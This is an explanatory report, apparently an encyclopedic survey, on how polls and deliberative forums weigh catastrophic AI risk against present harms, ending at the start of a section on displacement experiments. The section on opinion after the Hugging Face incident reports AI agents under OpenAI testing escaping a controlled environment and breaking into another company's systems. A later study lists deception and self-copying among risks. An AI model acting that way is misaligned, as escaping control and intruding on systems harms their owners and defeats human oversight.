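# How citizens' forums weigh catastrophic AI risk against present harms

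## The question and the methods used to answer it

Since 2023, governments, universities, charities and AI companies have run deliberative forums on artificial intelligence, in which members of the public learn about the subject, discuss it and say what should happen next. Some forums last a few hours and others several weekends. One of the most contested questions about them is how participants weigh the chance of an AI catastrophe against the harm that AI systems already do.

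### The dispute over extinction warnings

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit organisation, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. According to a preamble reported in the German broadcaster DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers kept the statement short because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks and a brief text might open up discussion.

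Critics replied that talk of extinction distracts from the harm AI is doing now. Nature's 2023 editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the image of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race to build it, which brings technology firms investment and weakens the case for regulating them. It also argued that this image lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate while other communities go unheard. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let's Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender called the threat to humanity imaginary and pointed instead to wrongful arrests, deepfake pornography, wage theft through management software, and discrimination in housing and health care.

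Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) made a more careful objection in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, arguing that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. They wrote that if the signatories believed existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the industry leaders among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything to governments.

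The charge of distraction is older than the statement. Two months earlier, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023) answered on 31 March that the letter dwelt on hypothetical risks and addressed none of the ongoing ones, such as the exploitation of workers and the theft of data. Kate Crawford, a scholar of AI's social effects, had already made the argument against warnings from Elon Musk and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in the New York Times' *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem*. She and the lawyer Ryan Calo had also argued to scientists, in *There is a blind spot in AI research*, that fears about future AI were distracting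 researchers from deployed systems. On 2 November 2026, Mills (2026), in *AI doomsday hype is "stealing all the attention" from immediate threats*, reported that Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school, was still making the charge.

People who call catastrophic AI risk a "distraction" may be making any of several claims, and public opinion is relevant to only some of them. One is that AI will not escape human control. In *Views on AI aren't binary*, Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024) treat disagreement about the likelihood of such an escape as one root of the wider dispute, and no survey or assembly can settle it. Another is about motive. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball describes extinction as a story that the AI industry itself has imposed. Public opinion is relevant to a third claim, about attention, which implies that people who hear warnings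 of catastrophe will care less about present harms. Researchers have since tested this by experiment.

Defenders of the warnings mostly deny that anyone has to choose between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophe. Brauner and Chan, in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, argued that work on AI's current problems could also help prevent extinction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, named misinformation and malicious use as immediate risks in the press release that announced the statement. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, complained that critics wanted to push the question of existential risk aside just as it had reached the White House and Downing Street. *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, an autumn 2026 essay from AI as Normal Technology, belongs to neither camp. It treats the extinction warnings as sincere but mistaken, and grants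 that societies spend far too little on defence against other catastrophes.

Those who warn of catastrophic AI risk and those who stress present harms both say that the public is with them. The Center for AI Safety said its statement affirmed growing public sentiment, and cited a poll about whether AI threatens humanity's future. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses human abilities, until there is scientific consensus that it is safe and "strong public buy-in". The institute's press officer cited a poll to show that the buy-in was missing (Hardin, in *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*). More than 100 trade unions, human rights groups and other organisations wrote to the British prime minister before his AI summit of November 2023, saying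 that for "many millions of people" the harms of AI are "felt in the here and now" (Cantwell-Corn, 2023, in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a "missed opportunity"*).

Neither kind of evidence fully supports the claim it is used for. A poll may find that people fear for humanity's future, but that does not show they want governments to deal with extinction before anything else. Counting the people harmed by algorithms does not show how they or their neighbours would rank the dangers if asked. Some participants in the dispute have declined, on the public's behalf, to choose between present and future risks. Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, quoted a working group whose members thought that both present harms and uncertain future hazards needed urgent attention (VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*), and a few writers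 now want the two camps to form an alliance.

### Catastrophic risk, present harms and the cases between

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes mass death, permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Present harms are those already occurring or close at hand, such as misinformation, job loss, biased decisions, loss of privacy and fraud. One danger can fall under both terms, because the first is defined by size and the second by timing. The more common labels, "long term" and "short term", are more misleading. As Bristow and colleagues point out, bias and inequality will persist for the foreseeable future, while systems that people cannot control may do significant damage within a decade.

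Cyberattacks are the clearest of the cases that fall between present harm and catastrophic risk. With much the same skills, someone could use AI to empty a bank account, a present harm, or to keep a country's power grid down through a winter, a catastrophe. AI as Normal Technology notes that Lloyd's, the London insurance market, does not cover severe state-backed attacks because the losses could exceed what insurers can absorb. According to the essay, AI amplifies a systemic risk that already existed.

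Concentration of power is harder to classify as either a present harm or a catastrophic risk. DAIR counts it among the harms that AI companies are already causing. But if a few firms or officials gained power that nobody could later take away, most of humanity would permanently lose control, although some humans would still be in charge. Whether that is a "permanent loss of human control" depends on whose control is meant.

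Weapons are also hard to classify as either a catastrophic risk or a present harm. Bova (2023), in *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity*, reports that Hendrycks listed AI-assisted bioweapons among the routes to large-scale harm, a case in which a person does the killing and no machine has to rebel. Nature's editors, who wanted less talk of doomsday, warned that an arms race in AI-powered military technology was under way and raising the risk of catastrophic conflict.

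How analysts classify these cases affects the results. Suppose a questionnaire lists "terrorists use AI to make a weapon" and "AI escapes human control" as separate items, and most people choose the first. One analyst will report that the public fears catastrophe, and another that it fears a familiar kind of criminal with better tools.

### Four ways of asking the public

Most of the evidence comes from four methods, which trade breadth against depth. In *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, Weinberg (2026) writes that deliberation requires participants to have relevant information, roughly equal chances to speak and be heard, and a willingness to look to the common good. Small groups can meet these requirements, he writes, but they are less representative and reach fewer people. Large consultations are more representative and reach more people, but have more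 trouble meeting the requirements.

An opinion survey is the broadest and shallowest of the four methods. A polling company asks a sample of adults, often one or two thousand for a national poll, the same questions by telephone or online. Each respondent answers alone, usually within 15 minutes and with no briefing beyond the wording of the questions. The company then weights the answers so that underrepresented groups count for more, and publishes percentages. For a simple random sample of n people, the margin of error at 95% confidence is at most about 0.98/√n, which is 3 percentage points for 1,000 people and 13 for 60. Many online polls use panels of volunteers, and for those the formula understates the uncertainty. It also doesn't account for respondents who had never thought about the matter before being asked.

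Citizens' assemblies and juries involve far fewer people for far longer. Organisers select members by lot (sortition), usually with quotas for age, sex, education and region. They typically send out many random invitations and draw the final group from those who accept, so the members are people willing to give up the time. Members hear and question experts, discuss the issue in small groups with a facilitator, then draft recommendations and vote on them. The Belgian panel of 2024, which Connected by Data's *Options for a Global Citizens Assembly on AI* describes, had 60 randomly selected citizens who met over three weekends to consider the development of AI in Europe. A jury is usually smaller, often one or two dozen people, and may finish in a few days. The members' recommendations and reasons are published in a written report. Given the margin above, a vote of 40 to 20 is a poor guide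 to the exact split in the country, but it is useful for showing what people recommend once they have heard the evidence.

A Deliberative Poll, the design of the political scientist James Fishkin, combines the two. Researchers survey a sample of people, often several hundred, and send them balanced briefing material. The participants then spend a weekend, or several hours online, in moderated small groups and in sessions where they put questions to experts. Afterwards they answer the same survey again, in private, and nobody asks them to agree on a text. A control group answers both surveys without deliberating, which lets the researchers remove the effect of whatever was in the news that month:

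effect of deliberation = (participants after − participants before) − (control after − control before)

If support for a proposal rose from 40 to 55 per cent among participants and from 40 to 45 per cent in the control group, the researchers would attribute 10 points of the participants' increase to deliberation. Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* describes a poll with this before-and-after design on the use of AI to place refugees, run a welfare-to-work programme and inform parole decisions. The results are reported as percentages and average scores, as in an ordinary survey, but they reflect the views of people who have had some time to think.

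Participants in a wiki survey never meet. The organisers write a set of seed statements in answer to a question, and a website shows each visitor two at random. The visitor picks one, or passes, and sees another pair. People can stop after five choices or make hundreds, and they can add their own statements, which join the pool once a moderator approves them. The organisers may recruit a sample or let anyone with the link vote. Fifty statements make 1,225 possible pairs, so hardly anybody judges them all, and a statistical model estimates the missing choices. Each statement gets a score from 0 to 100, the estimated chance that it would beat another statement picked at random. Polis, a related tool, has participants agree or disagree with one statement at a time and then groups those who vote alike.

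### Concern, priority and support for a policy

Concern, priority and policy support are different measurements, though campaigners and journalists often treat them as one. Concern is how worried people say they are about a risk. Priority is how they rank that risk against others. Policy support is whether they back a particular policy, such as a pause in developing more powerful AI. A person can be high on one and low on another without being confused.

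Marta, an invented respondent, keeps the accounts for a haulage firm. A pollster asks how worried she is that AI could lead to human extinction, and she answers "very worried". The pollster then lists ten risks and asks which one the government should deal with first, and she picks job loss. Finally, the pollster asks whether she would support a pause on the development of more powerful AI, and she says yes.

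Marta's answers are consistent. She thinks extinction would be the worst of the listed harms, but also that her own job may go within two years and that her government could do something about it. Her ranking follows the reasoning of Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, who argue that importance alone does not make something a priority. A pause appeals to her on both counts because it might make the technology safer and would certainly give accountants a little longer in their jobs. Campaigners who cite her support for a pause as proof that she puts extinction first misread her, as do critics who conclude from her vote for jobs that she doesn't care about extinction.

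The wording of a question determines whether it measures concern, priority or support for a policy. Marta can be very worried about all ten items, and a survey that asks about each risk separately will record that. A ranking makes her place some items above others. Her support for a policy also depends on other things, including what the measure would cost, whether she trusts those who would enforce it and what the alternatives are. The documents in the dispute also differ in which of the three they address. The signatories of the 2023 statement made a claim about priority, though a soft one, since "alongside" leaves room for much else at the top of the list, and they proposed no policy. The pause letter and the 2025 call were about policy, while the poll that accompanied the 2023 statement was about concern.

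The methods also differ in what they measure. A survey can measure all three if its designers think to ask. An assembly mainly produces policy, so readers have to infer the members' priorities from the order of the recommendations and the size of the votes. Deliberative Polls mostly measure how support for specific proposals changes. A wiki survey measures only relative preference. If every participant were terrified of extinction but slightly more anxious to stop fraud, the statement on extinction would lose every time it was paired with the one on fraud, and the score would not show how much participants feared extinction.

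### The agenda

A forum's agenda consists of the organisers' question, the briefing, the experts and the options on offer, and it limits what anyone can learn from the result. In the Deliberative Poll that Stanford CDDRL describes, participants considered refugees, welfare and parole. If none of them mentioned extinction, that would not mean they were indifferent to it, because it was not on the agenda.

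Organisers can just as easily make the opposite error. If they convene a jury on the dangers of superintelligence, brief it on loss of control and call witnesses who study the problem, the members will discuss catastrophe. Their alarm may be well founded and lasting, but the event cannot show that they would have raised the matter themselves or ranked it above rents and hospitals. The choice of witnesses matters as much as the question. Nature quoted Amba Kak, who directs the AI Now Institute, a research group on AI's social effects, saying that industry letters draw "boundaries around who counts as an expert". Organisers also draw such boundaries when they choose witnesses, whether the list favours catastrophic risk or present harms.

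The options offered constrain people more directly. If a ballot lists only stronger audits, clearer labels and a new regulator, participants who want a pause cannot vote for one. Assemblies that write their own recommendations have more freedom, but a question such as "How can our country make the best use of AI?" invites proposals for using AI and hardly any for stopping it. Wiki surveys are the least restrictive because participants can add options the organisers left out. The seed statements still set the tone, though, and statements added late collect fewer votes, so their scores are less certain.

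A forum's results can bear on the dispute only once we know whether catastrophe was on the agenda and whether participants could choose a pause. If Marta sat on a panel about AI in public services, its report would probably include her views on automated benefit decisions but not her fear for humanity's survival. If she sat on a jury about superintelligence, she might vote for a pause, and the organisers would not learn that job loss worries her more.

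## What opinion surveys find

Most Americans are uneasy about AI and would like its makers to slow down. In an October 2026 poll by the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Los Angeles Times, 2026). An Economist/YouGov poll that May found 71% saying "too fast" (Tech Newsday, 2026). In a late-winter NBC News poll, 57% of registered voters thought the costs of AI outweighed its benefits and 34% thought the opposite (Washington Times, 2026). Gallup (2026) found that 27% trust businesses "a lot" or "some" to use AI responsibly.

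People who are uneasy about AI may hold almost any view of catastrophic risk, since their distrust can come from worries about deepfakes, job losses or extinction. When pollsters ask specifically about extinction, the share who seem to fear it ranges from a third to three-quarters, and much of that variation comes from how the question is asked.

### How the form of the question changes the answer

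In September 2026, 73% of American adults surveyed by Quinnipiac University were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Within weeks, ABC News, the Washington Post and Ipsos asked Americans to rate several possible consequences of AI, and 33% saw a "high risk" of human extinction (The Pulse of NH, *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*).

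The Quinnipiac and ABC results are closer than they look. Quinnipiac's 73% combines 38% who were very concerned with 35% who were somewhat concerned, and the very concerned group is only five points larger than the ABC figure. Headlines tend to blur such distinctions. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reported on a Politico poll in which most people accepted that AI could destroy humanity, but a person can accept that without being terrified. About two-thirds of Americans saw a moderate risk of that outcome in a poll covered by The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026).

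The verb in a survey question also affects the answers. Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) found in July 2023 that three in four Democrats, and the same share of Republicans, thought AI could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. That year the Sentience Institute, which tracks American attitudes to AI, found that 48% were concerned that AI "is likely to cause human extinction". When it asked about "the possibility" of AI ending the human race, the share was 52%. Different samples probably explain some of the gap of more than 20 points, but it is also much easier to agree that AI "could eventually" threaten humanity than that it "is likely to" cause extinction.

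People also express more concern about AI when asked about the risk to society than the risk to themselves. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 adults in October 2025 for *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*. Nearly half (48.6%) put AI in the top two of five risk categories for society, but only 24.1% did so for themselves.

In most polls, people rate each risk separately, and readers then treat the percentages as a ranking. In the ABC poll, 73% saw a high risk that AI would hack secure computer systems, 65% that many jobs would disappear, 62% that people would lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, and 54% that inequality would grow. Extinction came last of the five, but respondents did not have to choose between the risks. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control,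 and about as many said the same about protecting workers.

Quinnipiac asked people to choose which worried them more, and 52% picked humans using AI to harm humanity while 33% picked autonomous AI agents doing the harm. In a CBS and YouGov poll, reported in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), most people worried that AI would harm people on its own, and even more worried that people would use it to harm others. Both of Quinnipiac's options concerned harm to humanity, so its 52% can't be read as the share of people who put present harms first.

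Chapman University's 2026 survey of Americans' fears ranked AI harming the political process third, behind corrupt officials and another world war, and AI hurting the economy seventh, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). Fears that AI would replace people at work or damage personal relationships were in the top 25. These fears are mostly about institutions and livelihoods, although a large enough political failure could also become a catastrophe.

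An open-ended question lets respondents answer in their own words instead of choosing from a list. It measures what is already on people's minds, and it usually favours familiar harms. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press about its poll, named job losses, including his own, as his main concern. He then mentioned the film *Terminator* and said that people relate to it. If an analyst recorded only his first answer, he would be counted as worried about jobs but not about killer robots. This is only one interview, but it shows why analysts need to report how they coded such answers.

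Most respondents choose caution when surveys set it against something else they might want, but the size of the majority varies with the alternative. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* reports that 73% of respondents to a September 2026 Reuters/Ipsos poll said safe and responsible development mattered more than staying ahead of the rest of the world, while 23% chose staying ahead. In a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if that was slower, and 23% wanted them to move fast despite errors, according to The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025). Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026) offered a more appealing alternative, minimal regulation "to promote innovation", and found a smaller majority for strict regulation, 59% to 25%.

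People also choose both options when a poll lets them. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 81% put safety ahead of leading the innovation race and 69% thought it important to keep competing with China, according to *86% من الأمريكيين يؤيدون فرض معايير سلامة مستقلة على شركات الذكاء الاصطناعي*, an Arabic-language report by Sada El-Balad. At least half of the sample must have given both answers.

### Support for a slowdown, a pause, a ban and testing

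Support for a pause depends on whether the survey offers a milder option. When Quinnipiac asked people to choose what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down for the same purpose. The current pace was preferred by 14%, and a faster one by 5%. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which has campaigned for a pause since 2023, reported that just under two-thirds of adults supported an immediate pause until safety is proven.

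Those figures, 30% and nearly two-thirds, conflict less than they seem to. The Future of Life Institute also found nearly three-quarters in favour of slow, heavily regulated development. The two shares add up to well over 100%, so more than a third of its respondents must have backed both policies. Quinnipiac asked respondents to choose the option closest to their view, and 77% chose either stopping or slowing, which is close to the institute's figure for slow development. Most likely, about a third of Americans have a pause as their first choice and a majority would accept one.

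Other pollsters also find that people prefer slowing AI development to stopping it. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55% thought slowing it would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing, while the rest were unsure or did not answer. CBS found that very few people wanted AI stopped completely, because most thought the United States needed it to compete and expected it to lead to medical discoveries.

A ban on superintelligence is a narrower proposal than stopping AI altogether, and it polls better. In September 2023, 63% of voters wanted regulation to actively prevent superintelligence, according to a YouGov survey for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours caution, reported in Vox's *AI that’s smarter than humans?* The Sentience Institute also found 63% support that year for banning artificial general intelligence smarter than humans. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (June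 2026) reported that some 82% of 1,007 likely voters agreed that companies should hold off building AI that outsmarts people until they can demonstrate control over it. People who expect the companies to succeed can agree with that statement, and so can people who never want such a system built.

Safety requirements have the broadest support. Quinnipiac found 86% in favour of making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", with 9% against. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), a poll for an advocacy group, asked a less demanding question because it didn't mention a slowdown, only whether companies should have to prove their systems safe before release. Neither question specified who would write the standards or what would happen to a company that failed to meet them. When YouGov asked in 2023 about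 a federal agency to regulate AI, which might do the testing, 56% were in favour and 14% against, leaving about 30% who took neither side.

The main American polls since the autumn of 2025 are listed below, newest first, with each question in paraphrase.

| Report | Pollster or sponsor | Date | Sample | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Pulse of NH | ABC News, Washington Post, Ipsos | October 2026 | US adults | How great is the risk of each consequence of AI? | "High risk": hacking 73%, job losses 65%, extinction 33% |
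| Los Angeles Times | AP-NORC | October 2026 | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | Too fast 64%, about right 27%, too slowly 8% |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Very 38%, somewhat 35% |
| Sada El-Balad | Quinnipiac University | Released 30 September 2026 | US adults | Should companies stop, slow down, keep the current pace or speed up? | 30%, 47%, 14%, 5% |
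| The Straits Times | Reuters, Ipsos | To 20 September 2026 | 1,277 adults | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | Good 55%, bad 13% |
| Rutgers University | Rutgers University | August 2026 | US adults | Strict regulation because of risks, or minimal regulation for innovation? | Strict 59%, minimal 25% |
| AI Policy Institute | AI Policy Institute | 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Do you agree that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they can show control? | Agree 82% |
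| Tech Newsday | The Economist, YouGov | May 2026 | US adults | Is AI moving too fast? | Too fast 71% |
| The Washington Times | NBC News | 27 February–3 March 2026 | 1,000 registered voters | Do AI's benefits outweigh its costs? | Costs greater 57%, benefits greater 34% |
| Eom and colleagues | University of Wisconsin–Madison | 7–16 October 2025 | 2,519 adults | How risky will AI be for society? | Top two of five categories 48.6% |
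| Future of Life Institute | Future of Life Institute | Published October 2025 | US adults | Do you support an immediate pause until safety is proven? | Just under two-thirds |
| Demand Progress | Demand Progress | 6–11 September 2025 | 2,000 adults | Could AI soon be used dangerously, for instance for weapons or blackmail? | Yes 63%, no 17%, unsure 20% |

### Advocacy groups and independent pollsters

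Advocacy groups and independent pollsters mostly agree on the direction of opinion. They differ more in how far their wording leads respondents toward an answer. In its June survey, the AI Policy Institute asked respondents whether they agreed with three statements, and between 82% and 86% agreed with each. One called for a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 88% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans agreed. Another said that Congress should ensure the risk of losing control of AI is addressed, and the institute reports 84% agreement. Both are easy to agree with, and none of the three statements, as the institute reports them, mentions a drawback.

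The AI Policy Institute's older work contains the most direct test of the dispute between present harms and catastrophic risk. In its *AIPI Survey*, fielded before the 2024 election, 1,053 respondents chose whether regulation should focus on "weaker but known threats" or "more dangerous but unknown threats". The second option won by 53% to 19%, with 28% undecided. This is poor evidence that Americans put catastrophe first, because describing one threat as "more dangerous" gives respondents a reason to pick it. The result might well have reversed if the options had been "harms people are suffering now" and "dangers that may never arrive".

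The same survey shows how much one sample's answers can change with the question format. When respondents had to choose whether AI progress should go faster or slower, with no middle option, 83% chose slower. Only 50% agreed that it would be a good thing if progress "was stopped or significantly slowed", while 33% disagreed and 17% were unsure. Respondents who wanted a modest slowdown could choose "slower" in the first question and disagree with the second statement.

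TIME's *Voters Value Safe AI Growth Over China Competition* reported a June 2024 poll in which 75% of both Democrats and Republicans preferred "a careful controlled approach" to AI over moving as fast as possible. Daniel Colson, executive director of the AI Policy Institute, told the magazine that respondents wanted guardrails and did not see stopping AI development as an option.

The choice of which survey results to report can mislead as much as the wording of the questions. *AI Polling Memo* (2026), from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, cites a March 2026 Ipsos survey in which 66% agreed that AI development needs to slow down. Ipsos is independent, but Public Citizen chose which of its results to include. Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute are also among the organisations behind *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a March 2026 call to keep humans in charge of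 AI. Such endorsements show the positions of organisations, and a poll would be needed to find out whether their members or the public agree.

Independent pollsters can also use slanted wording. The Axios Harris question linked the fast option to "errors" but mentioned no drawback to the slow one. The strongest evidence comes from questions in which an independent pollster names a drawback and most respondents still favor the policy, as they did in Quinnipiac's question on safety standards.

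### Agreement bias, low salience and thin knowledge

In 2023, the Sentience Institute tested for agreement bias, the tendency to say yes to a statement whatever it asserts. Seventy-one per cent of respondents supported government regulation that slows AI, but 37% opposed it when asked about opposition instead. The two shares add up to 108%, but they could not exceed 100% if everyone had a settled view.

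A simple model shows what this does to the headline. Suppose a share *a* of people agree with either version, while *s* truly support the regulation and *o* truly oppose it. Then

*s* + *a* = 71 and *o* + *a* = 37, with *s* + *o* + *a* ≤ 100.

Adding the first two equations gives *s* + *o* + 2*a* = 108, so *a* is at least 8. Genuine support is therefore at most 63%, and could be as low as 34% if everyone who voiced opposition was being agreeable. The model is crude, since people may also misread a question, but it suggests treating a 71% result on an agree/disagree item as an upper limit on genuine support.

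Eom and colleagues included pairs of opposed statements, which allow a similar check. In their sample, 45.4% agreed that AI in science and technology would make life better for the average person, but only 34.6% disagreed that it would make life worse. Similarly, 34.9% agreed with "worse" and 25.9% disagreed with "better". Each view received about ten points more support when people could express it by agreeing. People who expect no change should disagree with both statements, which would raise the disagreement figures, so the preference for agreeing is probably real.

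Salience is how much people think about an issue when nobody has raised it. If it is low, a respondent may first think about losing control of AI when the pollster mentions it, and saying "very important" takes no effort. Every item that sounds worthwhile then scores highly, as human control and worker protection did in AP-NORC's polling. Low salience inflates the breadth of concern much more than its intensity, which is a reason to look at the "very concerned" figure first. Salience may now be rising, since 69 per cent of respondents told Reuters and Ipsos in September 2026 that they had followed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown.

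Limited knowledge has a less predictable effect. The Sentience Institute asked people when several kinds of advanced AI would arrive, but did not define the terms. The median answers were two years for artificial general intelligence and five years for both human-level AI and superintelligence, although many researchers use "artificial general intelligence" and "human-level AI" to mean much the same thing. A majority in the same survey supported banning AI smarter than humans, but 72% also supported a global ban on robot-human hybrids, another undefined term. Some of the support for banning superintelligence may therefore reflect wariness of anything that sounds like science fiction. In the Wisconsin data, 39.7% said they knew what people mean when they say that AI is hallucinating, and about 30% chose the neutral option when asked whether AI would make ordinary life better or worse.

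Many people give no opinion on AI when a poll makes that easy. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society and 11% a positive one, while the other half were unsure or gave no answer. A few weeks later, almost everyone in the ABC poll chose a side, with 57% calling AI bad for society and 42% good. If the two questions are comparable, people with no firm view lean towards optimism when pressed. A campaigner could cite the Reuters poll to show that critics outnumber enthusiasts by more than three to one, or the ABC poll to show a much closer split.

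Some researchers try to give respondents the knowledge they lack. The University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation (2025) told survey respondents that some experts fear highly autonomous AI could become uncontrollable and cause massive harm, and that other experts disagree. Such briefings produce more considered answers than questions asked without background. They also introduce the idea of losing control of AI to people who might never have thought of it.

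### Opinion after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped a controlled environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, major AI companies called for a slowdown, and a researcher at Anthropic resigned over fears that AI might wipe out humanity. A pollster can show whether such events changed opinion only by asking the same question before and after them.

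In March 2026, 55% of adults surveyed thought AI would do more harm than good in their day-to-day lives and 34% thought it would do more good than harm, according to trend figures from the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026). In September the figures were 53% and 34%. Texas Scorecard's *Poll Finds Americans Are Increasingly Opposed to Data Center Construction* (2026) reports that the March sample was 1,397 adults, which gives a margin of error of nearly 3 points, so the two-point change could be sampling error.

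In Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share of people who thought AI was having a negative effect on society rose from 36% in August to 39% in September, the highest since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March. Each poll has a margin of error of 3 points, so the margin on the difference is roughly 4 points, and chance could explain the rise. The August poll also came after the incident, so this comparison tests only the effect of the September warnings.

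Comparing results from different pollsters is misleading here. The Economist and YouGov found 71% saying "too fast" in May, and AP-NORC found 64% in October, so a reader might wrongly conclude that public concern fell after a hacking spree by AI agents.

Slower trends, which began before July, are easier to see. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that 63% of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, up 7 points in two years. Rutgers found that the share of respondents who felt angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026. Gallup's measure of trust fell from 31% in 2025 to 27% in 2026, but was still somewhat above its 2023 and 2024 levels.

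Views on extinction have shifted most along political lines. In 2023 liberals and conservatives were about equally concerned that AI might end humanity, at 42% and 45%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. By September 2026 the shares were 61% and 44%. Two polls three years apart cannot show when the change happened, and partisanship is at least as good an explanation as any incident, since President Trump backs fast development and has called the warnings a hoax. In the Rutgers data from late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans were confident that AI would act in the public interest. In the October 2026 ABC poll, 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans saw a high risk of extinction.

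There is little sign of a sudden shift in opinion. But the questions repeated across surveys are mostly about AI's overall effect, and people could grow more afraid of losing control of AI without changing their answers about day-to-day life.

### How voters and experts rate separate risks

When a poll asks whether something is a "high risk", respondents have to decide whether that means likely or severe. In *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks*, Gruetzemacher, Pilditch and colleagues (2024) asked 400 registered US voters and 120 AI experts to rate likelihood and impact separately for 18 scenarios, from bias and loss of privacy to terrorist weapons and the collapse of civilisation.

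Both groups thought existential scenarios were much less likely than other kinds, such as economic or ethical ones (regression coefficient −1.489), but much more damaging (0.958). This helps explain why extinction can come last in the ABC list while 73% are concerned about human survival. Respondents who take "high risk" to mean "probable" will rate extinction low even if they think it is the worst outcome on the list.

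Voters rated the risks as more likely than experts did, and the gap between the groups was about twice as large on impact (0.649) as on likelihood (0.306). The groups differed most over misuse, such as terrorists with AI weapons, which voters thought relatively more damaging, and over existential risks, which voters thought more likely. Voters who gave AI cyberattacks a high impact tended to do the same for financial meltdown, while experts grouped great-power war and authoritarianism with catastrophe. More than half of each group wanted international treaties, intergovernmental organisations or NGOs to manage the risks, and voters were keener than experts to slow AI development.

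The researchers conclude that governments should balance their efforts across all classes of risk, which they say "effectively" nullifies the dispute over whether to prioritize near-term or long-term concerns. The ratings do not fully support that conclusion, because respondents did not have to divide a budget or choose between risks. The expert sample is also small. The team emailed 8,000 authors from leading machine-learning conferences, offering a $50 gift card, and 120 agreed to take part.

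*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, June 2026) is a larger study, of 272 experts. Over three rounds in late 2025, they estimated how severe the harm from each of 24 risks would be by 2030. The study used the Delphi method, which is closer to deliberation than a poll is, because participants give anonymous ratings and reasons, read one another's, and may revise their ratings in later rounds.

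The experts gave five risks the highest expected severity under current policies: dangerous capabilities (such as AI systems able to deceive people or copy themselves), competitive dynamics (the race between developers or states), weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, and false information. The first two tied at 3.49 on a five-point scale. This mix gives little support to either side in the dispute over extinction warnings. According to MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary for general readers, the panel included people from banks and other large companies, AI safety institutes, universities and governments. An Australian bank funded the work and reviewed the design, though the researchers say it did not influence the data or analysis.

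The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if governments and companies carry on as they are. They put dangerous capabilities at 21.5%. With practical, affordable safeguards, five risks stayed above 10%, including inequality and unemployment. These figures are much higher than the roughly 3% chance of human extinction from AI this century that Saeri and colleagues quote from an earlier forecasting tournament, but the study defines catastrophe much more broadly than extinction. More than a million deaths would qualify, as would more than $100 billion in financial losses or the collapse of democratic norms. The researchers acknowledge that these thresholds may not be equivalent and that experts may have pictured different routes to them. Severe enough job losses would meet the financial threshold without killing anyone, so the panel's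 estimate for unemployment cannot be used as an estimate of catastrophic AI risk.

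## Experiments on whether warnings of catastrophe displace concern about present harms

Critics of the extinction warnings predict that people who hear them will care less about the harm AI does now. An experiment can check this. Researchers show warnings of catastrophe to one random group, show nothing to another, and ask both about present harms:

displacement = rating of present harms in the warned group − rating of present harms in the unwarned group

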